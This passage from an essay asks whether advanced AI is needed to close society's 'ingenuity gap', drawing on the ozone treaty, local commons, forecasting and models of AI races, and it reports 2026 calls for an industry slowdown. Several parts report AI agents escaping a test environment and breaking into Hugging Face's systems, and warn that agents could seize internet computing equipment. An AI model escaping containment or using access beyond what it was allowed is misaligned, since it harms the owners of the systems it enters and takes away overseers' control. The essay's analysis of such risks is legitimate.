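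They divide adaptation into avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them and remedying the damage. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords. A company can avoid some attacks by keeping its staff's contact details private. It can defend itself by training employees and letting very few of them open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted among the real ones can make the theft less useful. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) similarly argues that governments that want to lead in AI should make resilience a core part of their strategy.

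This is a good answer to the claim that new AI capabilities must lead to disaster. Many of the measures are cheap and familiar, which fits the NCSC's finding that good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it saw. But adaptation takes ingenuity, so it meets the increased need for ingenuity without disproving the increase. Adaptation is also harder when the danger keeps changing. A speed limit still works when new car models come out, but training staff to recognize clumsy AI-written emails may stop helping once the emails improve.

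### What AI has to do to narrow the gap

AI narrows the ingenuity gap only if it adds more usable solutions than problems. A gain in total ingenuity can hide a loss in one kind.

| Kind of ingenuity | Supply that AI adds | Requirement that AI adds | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 40 | 10 | 30 smaller |
| Social | 5 | 15 | 10 larger |
| Total | 45 | 25 | 20 smaller |

A society already short of social ingenuity would be even shorter of it, even though the total makes AI look like a clear success.

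The balance between the problems AI solves and those it creates probably differs by field. A new proof in pure mathematics rarely gives anyone urgent work to do. In software, AI helps overall if maintainers can repair flaws about as fast as AI finds them. Biology could be much harder if Amodei is right that attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders. New drugs need years of trials, while someone making a biological weapon would not wait for approval. AI could therefore widen the ingenuity gap in biology for years, even if it eventually produced far more cures than weapons.

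## Whether the gap could close without advanced AI

Anyone who claims that only advanced AI can close the ingenuity gap has to show that the alternatives would fail. The main alternatives are reforming institutions, simplifying what they have to manage, building narrower AI, and making better collective decisions. Institutional reform has the strongest record. Its best-known success is probably the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

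### How governments protected the ozone layer

The ozone layer shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use in the 1930s and seemed ideal for refrigerators, spray cans and insulation because they were cheap, stable and nontoxic. They passed the usual safety tests, but nobody had considered how they might affect the atmosphere 30 miles up.

Scientists discovered the danger without looking for it. James Lovelock, who had invented an instrument for detecting traces of CFCs, found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere, according to Maxwell (1997). In 1973, two researchers studying rocket emissions worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades, but they thought there was very little chlorine in the stratosphere. A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified CFCs as a source,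 because they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine.

Getting countries to agree was harder. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls that the European Community relied on data from the companies that made CFCs. His team came across an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French manufacturer. An Indian diplomat told him, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution."

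The evidence was also incomplete. Thirty years of measurements showed no clear loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and models predicted no global loss for at least another 20 years. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s, but most scientists considered this an anomaly. American and Japanese satellites had missed the drop because their computers rejected such low readings as errors.

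Governments signed the treaty anyway, partly because some manufacturers had changed their minds. In GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, a scholar named Najam explains that American and European market leaders faced growing competition from countries such as Mexico, India and China, and realized they could switch to substitutes faster than their rivals. DuPont was the first to support regulation. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, also finds that DuPont and its British competitor ICI helped shape governments' positions. Voters seem to have mattered less. Dialogue Earth points out that newspapers hardly covered the issue while officials were developing much of the policy.

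The negotiators designed the treaty so that governments could tighten it later. Independent panels of experts regularly reviewed the science and the available substitutes, and governments eventually expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely and to help developing countries pay for the change, according to the Multilateral Fund's *The challenge*. The panels and the fund are examples of social ingenuity. They also encouraged technical ingenuity, because companies had more reason to develop substitutes once they knew CFCs would be phased out.

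By 2011, countries had cut their use of ozone-depleting substances by about 98%, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012). The ozone layer is recovering slowly and unevenly. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), but NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributes its size to the weather and says that recovery is still on track. WMO has also warned that scientists are losing the ability to track the recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

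The Montreal Protocol shows that countries can solve a global problem without AI before it becomes a disaster, but not that they can solve every such problem. A few large companies dominated the CFC market and could profit from the substitutes. Much more of the world economy depends on fossil fuels, and replacing them faces stronger political resistance.

### What local institutions can do

Many resource problems do not need a treaty. Homer-Dixon's 1995 article cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom for the point that villages and households, as well as leaders, produce social ingenuity. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state.

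One was the Swiss village of Törbel, where farmers shared a summer pasture. Each had a reason to graze as many cows as possible, but a rule from 1517 stopped them from sending up more cows than they could feed over the winter. This tied each family's share to something neighbors could easily check, and the official who caught a cheat could keep part of the fine.

Ostrom found that lasting arrangements had clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small. The users could also change the rules themselves. She included failures as well, such as overcrowded Turkish fisheries, which makes the pattern more convincing than successes alone would.

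The successful groups Elinor Ostrom studied had between 50 and 15,000 members, and eight billion people would find it much harder to watch one another's carbon emissions. She thought larger systems could work if people built them up in layers from smaller ones. But the local scale is the right one for many of the water, soil and forest shortages in Homer-Dixon's original article. An outside adviser, human or AI, may also know less about a pasture than the people who use it.

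### Simplifying, as Byzantium did

A society can also close the gap by needing less ingenuity. Tainter thinks societies rarely simplify themselves on purpose, but in later work he describes how the Byzantine Empire did. In the seventh century, Arab armies took Syria and Egypt, and the empire lost much of its tax revenue. By Tainter's account, the government cut its soldiers' pay and gave them land that their families could keep in return for military service. The soldiers then largely supported themselves, so the state could manage with fewer officials. The empire survived and later expanded again.

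Historians disagree about how deliberate this was, and many think soldiers acquired land gradually instead of through a planned reform. The losses were also large, as cities shrank, people used coins less in trade, and education declined. By Homer-Dixon's constant-satisfaction benchmark, a society has not closed the gap if simplifying makes its people miserable.

A modern version would have to be gentler. *Connected crises contain opportunities for a better world* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a World Inequality Lab plan that combines clean energy and much greater equality with "sufficiency", which means shorter working hours, less use of raw materials, and large changes in diet and land use. People might accept owning less if they had more free time and security. But the plan calls for a drastic redistribution of wealth and power, and people who expect to lose either will resist it.

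Some simplification is much cheaper. Removing half the approvals for a power line reduces the need for ingenuity without making anyone poorer, provided the remaining ones catch the bad projects. Slack, such as a grain reserve, can also be affordable. If a country had 60 million people who each ate 200 kilograms of grain a year, a three-month reserve would be 3 million tons. At $250 a ton, it would cost $750 million, or $12.50 per person. If annual storage cost 10% of that, it would add $1.25 per person each year. With such a reserve, officials would no longer have to improvise a rescue within weeks of a bad harvest abroad.

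### Narrow AI and AI that does not act

AlphaFold is the best argument for narrow AI, because it gave biologists an enormously useful tool without anyone having to build a general-purpose system. By 2022, Google DeepMind had used it to predict the structures of about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

AlphaFold depended on unusually good data, however. Its developers trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. Few fields have comparable data. Researchers cannot train a narrow system on peace treaties in the same way, for example, because there are too few of them and people disagree about which ones were good.

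The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a wider range of tools. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. A protein predictor is intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre would let companies build systems that are strong in one or two of these respects, but would limit computing power to prevent them from building ones strong in all three.

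Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. For example, it might estimate a 70% chance that a proposed drug works and suggest which experiment would reduce the uncertainty most. It could also estimate the chance that an action proposed by another AI system would do harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

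One objection is that general, autonomous systems will outcompete these tools. A company that uses an agent may finish before one whose tool has to wait for a person to approve every step. The most impressive recent results also came from general systems, including the Navier–Stokes proof found by thousands of OpenAI's agents. And a tool that gives good advice is easy to turn into an agent with a short program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answer.

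This objection is strong as a prediction of what companies will do if nobody stops them, but it leaves open whether narrower systems could supply enough ingenuity. CFCs outcompeted their substitutes for decades until governments restricted them. Limits on AI would be harder to enforce, because software is easier to copy and hide than a chemical plant, but whether to impose them is a political choice.

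Scientist AI is not clearly an alternative to advanced AI. If it could reason as well as experts in most fields, it would itself count as advanced AI, though without goals of its own. It would then support the claim that society needs machine intelligence, but not the claim that society needs autonomous machines. Today's general models do not count as advanced AI, since Epoch's tests showed that they do not yet match skilled people across most intellectual work. But they have already produced proofs, algorithms and safer software, so some of the benefits people expect from advanced AI can come before it does.

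### Forecasting and citizens' assemblies

Better collective judgment could help governments choose among the ideas they already have. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament on questions such as whether a particular leader would lose power. The winning team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, gave volunteers brief training, grouped the best together, and averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records. The team did so much better than the other university teams that the agency stopped funding them after two years.

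Averaging works because different people's mistakes partly cancel out. If each of *n* forecasters typically misses by *σ* percentage points and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, their average typically misses by

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If 25 forecasters each miss by 20 points and their errors are unrelated, the average of their forecasts misses by only 4. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, it misses by about 11. Averaging therefore helps a group of like-minded experts much less than a varied one.

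Most of the questions in the tournament had clear answers within about a year. Nobody has comparable evidence for forecasts about what a tax reform will do in thirty years. Governments also often have political reasons to ignore accurate forecasts.

Citizens' assemblies are better suited to disputes about values. In 2016, Ireland selected 99 citizens to discuss several questions, including abortion, which politicians had avoided for decades. They heard from experts and campaigners over several weekends and recommended removing the near-total ban from the constitution. Parliament held a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters agreed. France had less success with its climate assembly of 150 citizens, which produced 149 proposals in 2020. The government rejected or weakened many of them because most, unlike the Irish recommendation on abortion, never went to a public vote.

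People are still experimenting with ways to combine these methods. Stanford Social Innovation Review suggests combining citizens' assemblies with horizon scanning, which looks for early signs of change, and Polis, an online platform for gathering opinions. The proposal is reasonable, but it comes without evidence that the combination leads to better decisions. AI can also help with deliberation, though Ireland did not need it.

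### Whether the alternatives are too slow

Someone who believes AI is necessary can accept all these successes and reply that they took too long and relied on the social ingenuity that is now scarce.

| Route | Example | What it supplied | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Montreal Protocol | A treaty, a fund and a market for substitutes | 13 years from the 1974 theory to the treaty, then 24 to cut use by 98% |
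| Simplification | Byzantium | A cheaper army and administration | Around two centuries before the empire was expanding again |
| Narrow AI | AlphaFold | Structures for about 200 million proteins | About six years from the start of the project |
| Collective judgment | Ireland's assembly | A proposal that voters accepted | Less than two years from the first meeting to the referendum |

This is a good reply in some cases. If a new disease were spreading quickly, a 37-year process would be useless. The Montreal Protocol also depended on governments being able to agree on the science, which may be harder now. And answering a shortage of social ingenuity with "better institutions" is circular unless someone can say who will build them and why they haven't already.

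A fair comparison with AI would measure the time until people benefit, because AI's ideas also have to get through legislatures, trials and building permits. Social ingenuity also varies from place to place. Ireland and Törbel had enough for the problems they faced, so other places may be able to copy what they did without waiting for the whole world to get better at cooperating.

The alternatives could also work together. In the earlier example, the requirement for ingenuity grew 3% a year and the supply 2%. Suppose that simpler rules cut the requirement's growth to 2.6%, and that better institutions and narrow AI each added 0.3 percentage points to the supply's growth. Both would then grow at 2.6%, and no gap would open, although none of the three remedies would have been enough alone. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether the real effects are large enough, so it is as unjustified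 to claim confidently that the alternatives must fail as that they will succeed.

### The cost of waiting for a solution

Belief in a future solution can also discourage people from using the remedies they already have. Some economists argue that poor countries should invest in growth now so that their descendants will be richer and better able to deal with scarcity. Homer-Dixon agreed in 1995 that extra capital would help, but he expected the later problems to be more complex and urgent, and the societies facing them to be more divided. He called it a "huge gamble" to wait until scarcities are critical and hope that ingenuity appears. If it doesn't appear, the soils, waters and forests may be beyond repair, so he favored prevention.

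His argument depends on how bad it is to be wrong. Suppose that prevention now costs *C*, that a breakthrough would later solve the problem for a smaller cost *c*, and that the damage without a breakthrough would cost *D*. If the chance of the breakthrough is *p*, waiting is cheaper on average only when

*p* > (*D* − *C*) ÷ (*D* − *c*).

The table uses *C* = 100 and *c* = 20.

| Cost if the breakthrough does not come | Chance of a breakthrough needed to justify waiting |
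|---|---|
| 150 (people can still act, at a higher price) | 38% |
| 500 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 92% |

Waiting for a breakthrough can be sensible if people can still fix the problem later, but if the damage would be severe and permanent, they would have to be almost certain that the breakthrough will come. A government that waits for proof of harm may also get it too late to prevent the damage. Benedick notes that chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled with no visible effect on ozone before it passed a threshold and the ozone collapsed.

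In October 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued for betting on a breakthrough. He was speaking in Washington at an energy summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank he funds, according to Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*. The hosts asked whether AI's energy demand could be met without giving up on conservation. Business Insider's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says we should go all in* (2024) quotes his answer that the world would miss its climate targets anyway because "we're not organized to do it." He added that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than limit AI and still have the problem.

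Schmidt wanted to invest heavily in producing the ingenuity, whereas the optimists Homer-Dixon criticized proposed to wait for it. He was talking about limits on AI, not about abandoning climate policy, and data centers cause only a small share of the world's emissions. If AI led to much cheaper clean energy, the extra emissions could be worth it.

But Schmidt gave no estimate of how likely this was, and his reason for the bet is also a reason to doubt it. If countries miss their targets because they are badly organized, they may also be too badly organized to deploy what AI invents. In his 2025 testimony to Congress, he said that AI's promise depends entirely on "a modern, resilient, and vastly expanded energy infrastructure". Building that infrastructure would take the kind of organization that he says is missing. Meanwhile, the environmental harm has already begun. Elsayed-Ali (2025) notes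 that emissions had risen by 48% at Google and 29% at Microsoft, even as both companies promoted AI as a way to help the environment.

In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Gary Marcus objects that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI and that a few billionaires should not make such a bet for everyone. Marcus would rather fund special-purpose AI for climate problems. He also argues that AI's promised breakthroughs have not materialized, but that claim is out of date now that general models have solved major problems in mathematics. His objection to a few billionaires deciding for everyone still applies. So does his question about which kind of AI would help the climate most, because a proof about fluid flow does not by itself make batteries cheaper.

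A country does not have to choose entirely between prevention and AI, because it can price carbon, build power lines and pay for AI research at the same time. If the AI breakthrough comes, the country will have spent more on prevention than it needed to, but that spending will have been worthwhile if the breakthrough does not come.

### What Homer-Dixon proposes now

Homer-Dixon still favors acting early, but he has become more interested in the opportunities a crisis creates. He told the Canada School of Public Service in 2026 that the chances of things going badly are "very, very high", but that he is more hopeful than he was 10 or 15 years ago. People can now see the crisis he had long expected, and breakdown may make them more willing to try something new. This view is compatible with his 1995 warning only if people develop and test their plans beforehand, which may be why he also urges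 governments to experiment and to be prudent.

Homer-Dixon's main proposal is to use the Polycrisis Core Model to choose what to aim for. In August 2026, he set out a two-stage route. By 2040, people would move the world to one of the roughly 67,000 scenarios that lead to the Hope attractor. After that, he expects the improvements to reinforce one another and carry the world to the attractor itself. He particularly stresses taking the steps in the right order and choosing ones that support each other.

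Technology plays a large part in this plan. The good future in the April version includes a "managed rollout" of information technology, which the team rates as better for people's well-being than a limited rollout or an unmanaged one. Homer-Dixon does not say that advanced AI must produce the plan's breakthroughs in clean energy and farming, so the plan neither depends on it nor rules it out.

The first stage is the difficult one because even the nearest of these scenarios requires changes to whole global systems. The model can help people choose a scenario to aim for, but they would still have to persuade governments and voters to pursue it.

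## How belief in AI's necessity affects the race to build it

A government that wants to slow down or simplify also has to think about its rivals. Tainter argues that competition can keep a state from simplifying even when it can no longer sustain its level of complexity. People often make a similar argument against slowing AI development, and those who think society needs AI have an extra reason to accept it.

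### Competing states

Tainter uses the term "peer polities" for neighboring states of roughly equal strength, such as the Maya centers. A state that simplified would save resources but become weaker than its neighbors, and one of them could take it over. Each state therefore has to match the others' spending on armies and administration, even when that spending exceeds its benefits. In Tainter's words, "Complexity must be maintained regardless of cost." The Maya centers competed in this way for centuries and then collapsed within a few decades of one another. He thinks they became exhausted together, and no outside power was near and strong enough to take advantage.

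Competition between states sometimes had better effects. European peasants gained little by abandoning their government if a similar one would replace it, so they demanded more influence over the one they had. Participatory government emerged in both ancient Greece and later Europe while states were competing, and Tainter doubts this was a coincidence.

If an AI company's customers will move to a rival while it spends six months on safety tests, the company is in a similar position to Tainter's states. A government may fear that limits on its own companies will leave it with weaker weapons than its enemies. Either might keep going even if it thought everyone would be better off slowing down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a US Treasury official arguing that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause."

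But a country that falls behind in AI does not necessarily lose its independence. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination. Manufacturing, energy, alliances and engineering talent also matter. Tainter's example of Byzantium shows that even a state under attack can sometimes survive scaling back.

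A company can also slow down without leaving the race. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its model development and is still one of the leading companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety measures people are asking for would set the United States back perhaps 1–2% in its race with China, while the country has a tenfold advantage in computing power. This is a blogger's rough estimate, and a long slowdown would set the country back further, but it shows that a choice between pausing and racing leaves out most of the options.

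The biggest difference is what the winner gets. A state that outlasted its neighbors could take their land, whereas a company that wins by neglecting safety may build a system that harms everyone, including the company.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model this danger mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

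A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity." The team doesn't care who succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

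*s* = *μ* ÷ (*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. For *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
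| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams both raise the risk here. A higher *μ* would lower it, because skill would matter more and cutting corners would help less.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the size of the leading team's lead limits how careful it can be. If the leader is ahead by *Δ* and has a safety level of *s*, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. That is worthwhile if *s* − *Δ* is more than *s*(1 − *e*), the value to the second team of letting the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between them. To discourage this, the leader limits *s* to *Δ*/*e*. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.4, while a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei similarly said that a country with a lead can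 use part of it for safety but faces a dilemma if its rivals are level.

These results have exceptions. If enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be very capable and has less need to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

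The model describes a single race with one winner. Real companies release one AI system after another and can learn from an accident such as the Hugging Face break-in, provided it is not too severe. The model's percentages are therefore not forecasts, but its account of enmity is plausible, because people take bigger risks to win when they think losing would be terrible.

### Slowing down together

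Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to be more careful, but their model does not include a joint slowdown. The following calculation adds one to a simplified version of the race, using invented numbers. Two equal teams race, the chance of disaster is 20% whoever wins, and each team values a rival's safe success at 0.6 of its own. To each team, racing is worth

0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.64.

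A team would accept a joint slowdown if it valued one at 0.8, perhaps because it expects safer AI later. But a team that thinks society will decline without AI might value the same slowdown at only 0.5, and would then rather race despite a one-in-five chance of disaster.

Even teams that want a slowdown may be tempted to cheat. If one team kept its promise and the other raced in secret, the cheater would be certain to win, which is worth 0.8. A team that values the slowdown at 0.75 would therefore do better by cheating, and so would its rival. But if both cheat, each gets 0.64, less than if both had kept the agreement. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the same term for the companies' situation. An agreement is much more likely to last if each side can check what the other is doing.

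### Three beliefs about who needs AI and when

People who call AI necessary may mean that society needs it eventually, that society needs it soon, or that only their own company or country would use it responsibly. The table uses the same 20% risk as before, with invented values for each belief. The last column assumes that if one team slows down alone, its rival wins.

| Belief | Rival's safe success | Both slow down | Both race | Slow down alone |
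|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society needs AI eventually | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Society needs AI soon | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Only we would use it responsibly | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

Someone who thinks only that society needs AI eventually has little reason to race. If AI will cure cancer, it will do so whether an American or a Chinese company builds it. Slowing down unilaterally leaves this person just 0.04 worse off than racing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lower enmity also leads teams to take more precautions, so the risk should fall.

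Any slowdown seems harmful to people who believe society needs AI soon, even one that every company joins. But this belief is not a reason to beat a rival. Someone who wants cures quickly should welcome another company's progress and might even share research with it.

Distrust of a rival makes losing to it much worse. The person in the last row loses 0.36 by slowing down alone, nine times as much as the people in the other two rows. Yet this person also gains the most from a joint slowdown, which is worth 0.8 compared with 0.44 for racing. So distrust leads to racing mainly when nobody can verify an agreement. But people who distrust a rival that much are also likely to expect it to cheat.

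Companies can also combine these beliefs. In a paper on how the United States and China might stand in 2028, Anthropic writes that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in AI. This is a claim about political systems, so a rival American company's success would be acceptable but China's would not.

### The call to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities (Amodei, 2026). He argues this even though he says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. He describes the urgency as personal, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

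He gives two reasons. AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, so its capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand and control them. He also thinks a more capable group of agents as badly aligned as the ones in the Hugging Face incident could cause a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

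Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
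3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei does not propose to stop training models, but he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. So he believes AI would bring enormous benefits, but not that society needs them too urgently to wait a little longer.

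Amodei mainly distrusts authoritarian governments. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. The model partly supports this, because a leader that is further ahead can be more careful. But China's commerce ministry responded with hostility, and Amodei's third step depends on China's government. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants; it might well race harder.

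Bauschard also points out a tension in the essay, which is that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, the United States may not be able to control it either. Amodei could reply that this is why he wants time for safety work. Still, the more likely its makers are to lose control of AI, the less it matters which country builds it first.

### How other leaders responded

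*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The wider industry was more divided. The table compares the positions Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* with the list of companies that signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris two months later.

| Leader | Position in September | Did the company sign in November? |
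|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed the slowdown | Yes |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Supported pacing, but not stopping | Yes |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomed "deliberate pacing," with broader control | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agreed with the direction | No |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Wrote "Dario is right" | No |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Opposed a coordinated slowdown | No |
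| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Opposed the push to slow down | No |

Altman rejected the argument that competition leaves no choice, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that OpenAI had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, and that Altman told employees the company was considering slower development.

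The opponents disagreed with Amodei mostly about whether companies need to coordinate. They did not argue that society needs AI too urgently to wait, at least in the remarks Huamani reports. Zuckerberg said that each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and can slow down by itself if necessary. Huang thought market forces were enough. The model gives a reason to doubt both, because each team's caution lowers only its own chance of winning, while everyone shares the benefit.

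Musk suggested that, as a safeguard, competitors review each other's new AI systems for a week or two, since they have the expertise and an incentive to keep one another honest. But they would also have an incentive to exaggerate the faults they found, and they would learn how capable their rivals were, which in the model tends to increase the danger. Independent evaluators could check a company's precautions without telling its competitors how capable its systems were.

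### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and says it is still open to others. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but listed only nine companies, leaving out Japan's Sakana AI.

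The signatories describe advanced AI as an unprecedented driver of economic, scientific and social progress, so they were able to support safety measures without giving up their hopes for AI. The developers promise to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting down models they control, including during training. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," but none of them promises to slow down.

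That makes signing a poor test of anyone's willingness to give up an advantage. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Without them, the declaration does little about their rivalry, the reason people most often give for not slowing down.

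Google and xAI did not sign, even though Hassabis and Musk had backed Amodei on pacing. The companies may have objected to the wording, or been more willing to praise a slowdown than to commit to outside evaluation.

In December, Amodei said he would support a pause only if it was global, verifiable and included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). This position fits the last row of the table of beliefs, where a joint slowdown is attractive but slowing down alone is the worst outcome. The condition also gives China's government, which had rejected his essay, an effective veto over a pause.

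### Talk of a race and of inevitability

The way people talk about AI may affect how hard they compete. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it leads people to see other countries as enemies and careful discussion as delay. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned the claim that the United States and China were already in an all-out race to superintelligence, and argued that repeating it could help bring such a race about.

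This could happen through a belief about what rivals will do. In the earlier calculation, a team gets 0.64 from racing and 0.48 from slowing down alone, so it should race once it is convinced that its rival will never slow down. If American officials say that China won't pause, Chinese officials can conclude that America won't either, and each side then has evidence for its fears. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei's position on China along these lines.

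Someone who calls AI necessary thinks people ought to build it, while someone who calls it inevitable thinks somebody will build it anyway. If AI were inevitable, nobody would have to show that society needs it, so the claim of inevitability can protect the claim of necessity from scrutiny. James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (December 2025) that predictions of inevitability make political choices look like fate and give authority to the people building the technology.

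Amodei has used this language too, calling humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Eight months later, he was asking companies and governments to change the speed of that passage. The two positions are consistent if AI's arrival is inevitable but its speed is not. But a country that can control the speed has much more choice than the word "inevitable" suggests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable.

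Talk of an AI race has continued since the Paris Call. On December 3, eight European groups agreed in Paris to work together to "win the AI race," according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026). Here such talk encouraged some cooperation, but only among organizations on the same side.

### Belief and commercial motives

Executives' statements cannot show whether belief in AI's necessity makes their companies race. A company that wants customers and investors has reason to build quickly and to say that society needs its product, whether or not that is true. Karpf attributes the race to companies seeking market share and investors' money. Amodei himself says that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom."

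Commercial motives can also explain support for a slowdown. When Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was preparing to go public and, in Karpf's view, was winning the race. A leading company has less to lose from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up, and may more easily afford stricter rules. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice companies' commercial advantage or America's lead. On the other side, Huang's company sells chips to AI developers, so it would probably lose sales if they trained fewer models.

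People can have these motives and still be sincere. Altman had been a leading advocate of rapid development but began to talk about pacing after his company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident explains his change of mind better than any change in how much he thought society needed AI or in how much money OpenAI could make. Delaying a model also costs money, so fear of an accident, or of its legal and political consequences, seems to have had some effect.

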